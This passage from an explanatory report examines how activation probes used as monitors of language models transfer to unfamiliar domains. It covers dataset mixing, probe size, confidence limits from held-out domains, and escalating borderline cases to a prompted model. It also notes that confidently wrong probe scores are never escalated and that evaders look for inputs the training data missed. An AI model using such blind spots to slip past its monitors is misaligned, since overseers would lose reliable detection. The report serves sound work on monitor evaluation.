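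Adding a related dataset can still reduce accuracy. Adding CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news summaries, to the 41 datasets lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy on another summary collection, XSum, from 79 to 58 per cent. The difference-of-means probe's accuracy fell from 76 to 68 per cent, while logistic regression's rose from 64 to 66. The fine-tuned model reached 96 per cent when trained on XSum itself. The model trained with CNN/DailyMail had probably learned a cue in those summaries that was misleading in XSum, and the other datasets did not prevent this.

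*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that supports scaling both data and probe capacity. The probes transferred widely, and performance was still improving at about 153,000 examples from 28 families of data. On most of the larger language models, however, the four probe designs, which ranged from linear to a small transformer, scored close together.

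The amount of data therefore mattered more here than in the truthfulness experiments, where ten examples per dataset were enough. Larger probes have more weights to fit, and it may take many samples to represent a varied family of examples. The close scores suggest that a simple probe can capture most of the available signal when the training data are broad enough, which is a reason to test a linear probe on held-out domains before training a larger one.

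### Why no collection covers every future domain

Developers can estimate transfer by leaving out each training domain in turn and testing the probe on it, but the number of domains limits how precise the estimate can be. Suppose a probe performs acceptably in all of 40 held-out domains. If future domains come from the same population, the share where it fails could still be as high as 7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With eight domains, it could be as high as 31 per cent. Thousands of extra examples from the same domains would make each domain's result more precise but wouldn't lower these limits.

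Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 answers from all seven question-answering datasets, then applied them to individual claims in longer texts, which is closer to actual use than a benchmark. Averaged over the new subjects, the best of these probes did about as well as measures of the model's uncertainty that need no training. But results varied by model and subject, and some probes were close to chance.

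Developers can also send uncertain cases to a more general classifier. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds and passed inputs that scored between them to a prompted language model. In their tests, sending 8 per cent of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower estimated error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. This method can correct the probe's mistakes only when their scores fall between the thresholds. If an unfamiliar cue leads the probe to a confident mistake, the input is not sent to the language model.

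The confidence limits for 40 or eight domains also assume that future domains resemble a random draw from the same population. This may not hold, because users' habits change, developers connect models to new tools, and people who want to avoid detection look for inputs that the training data missed.
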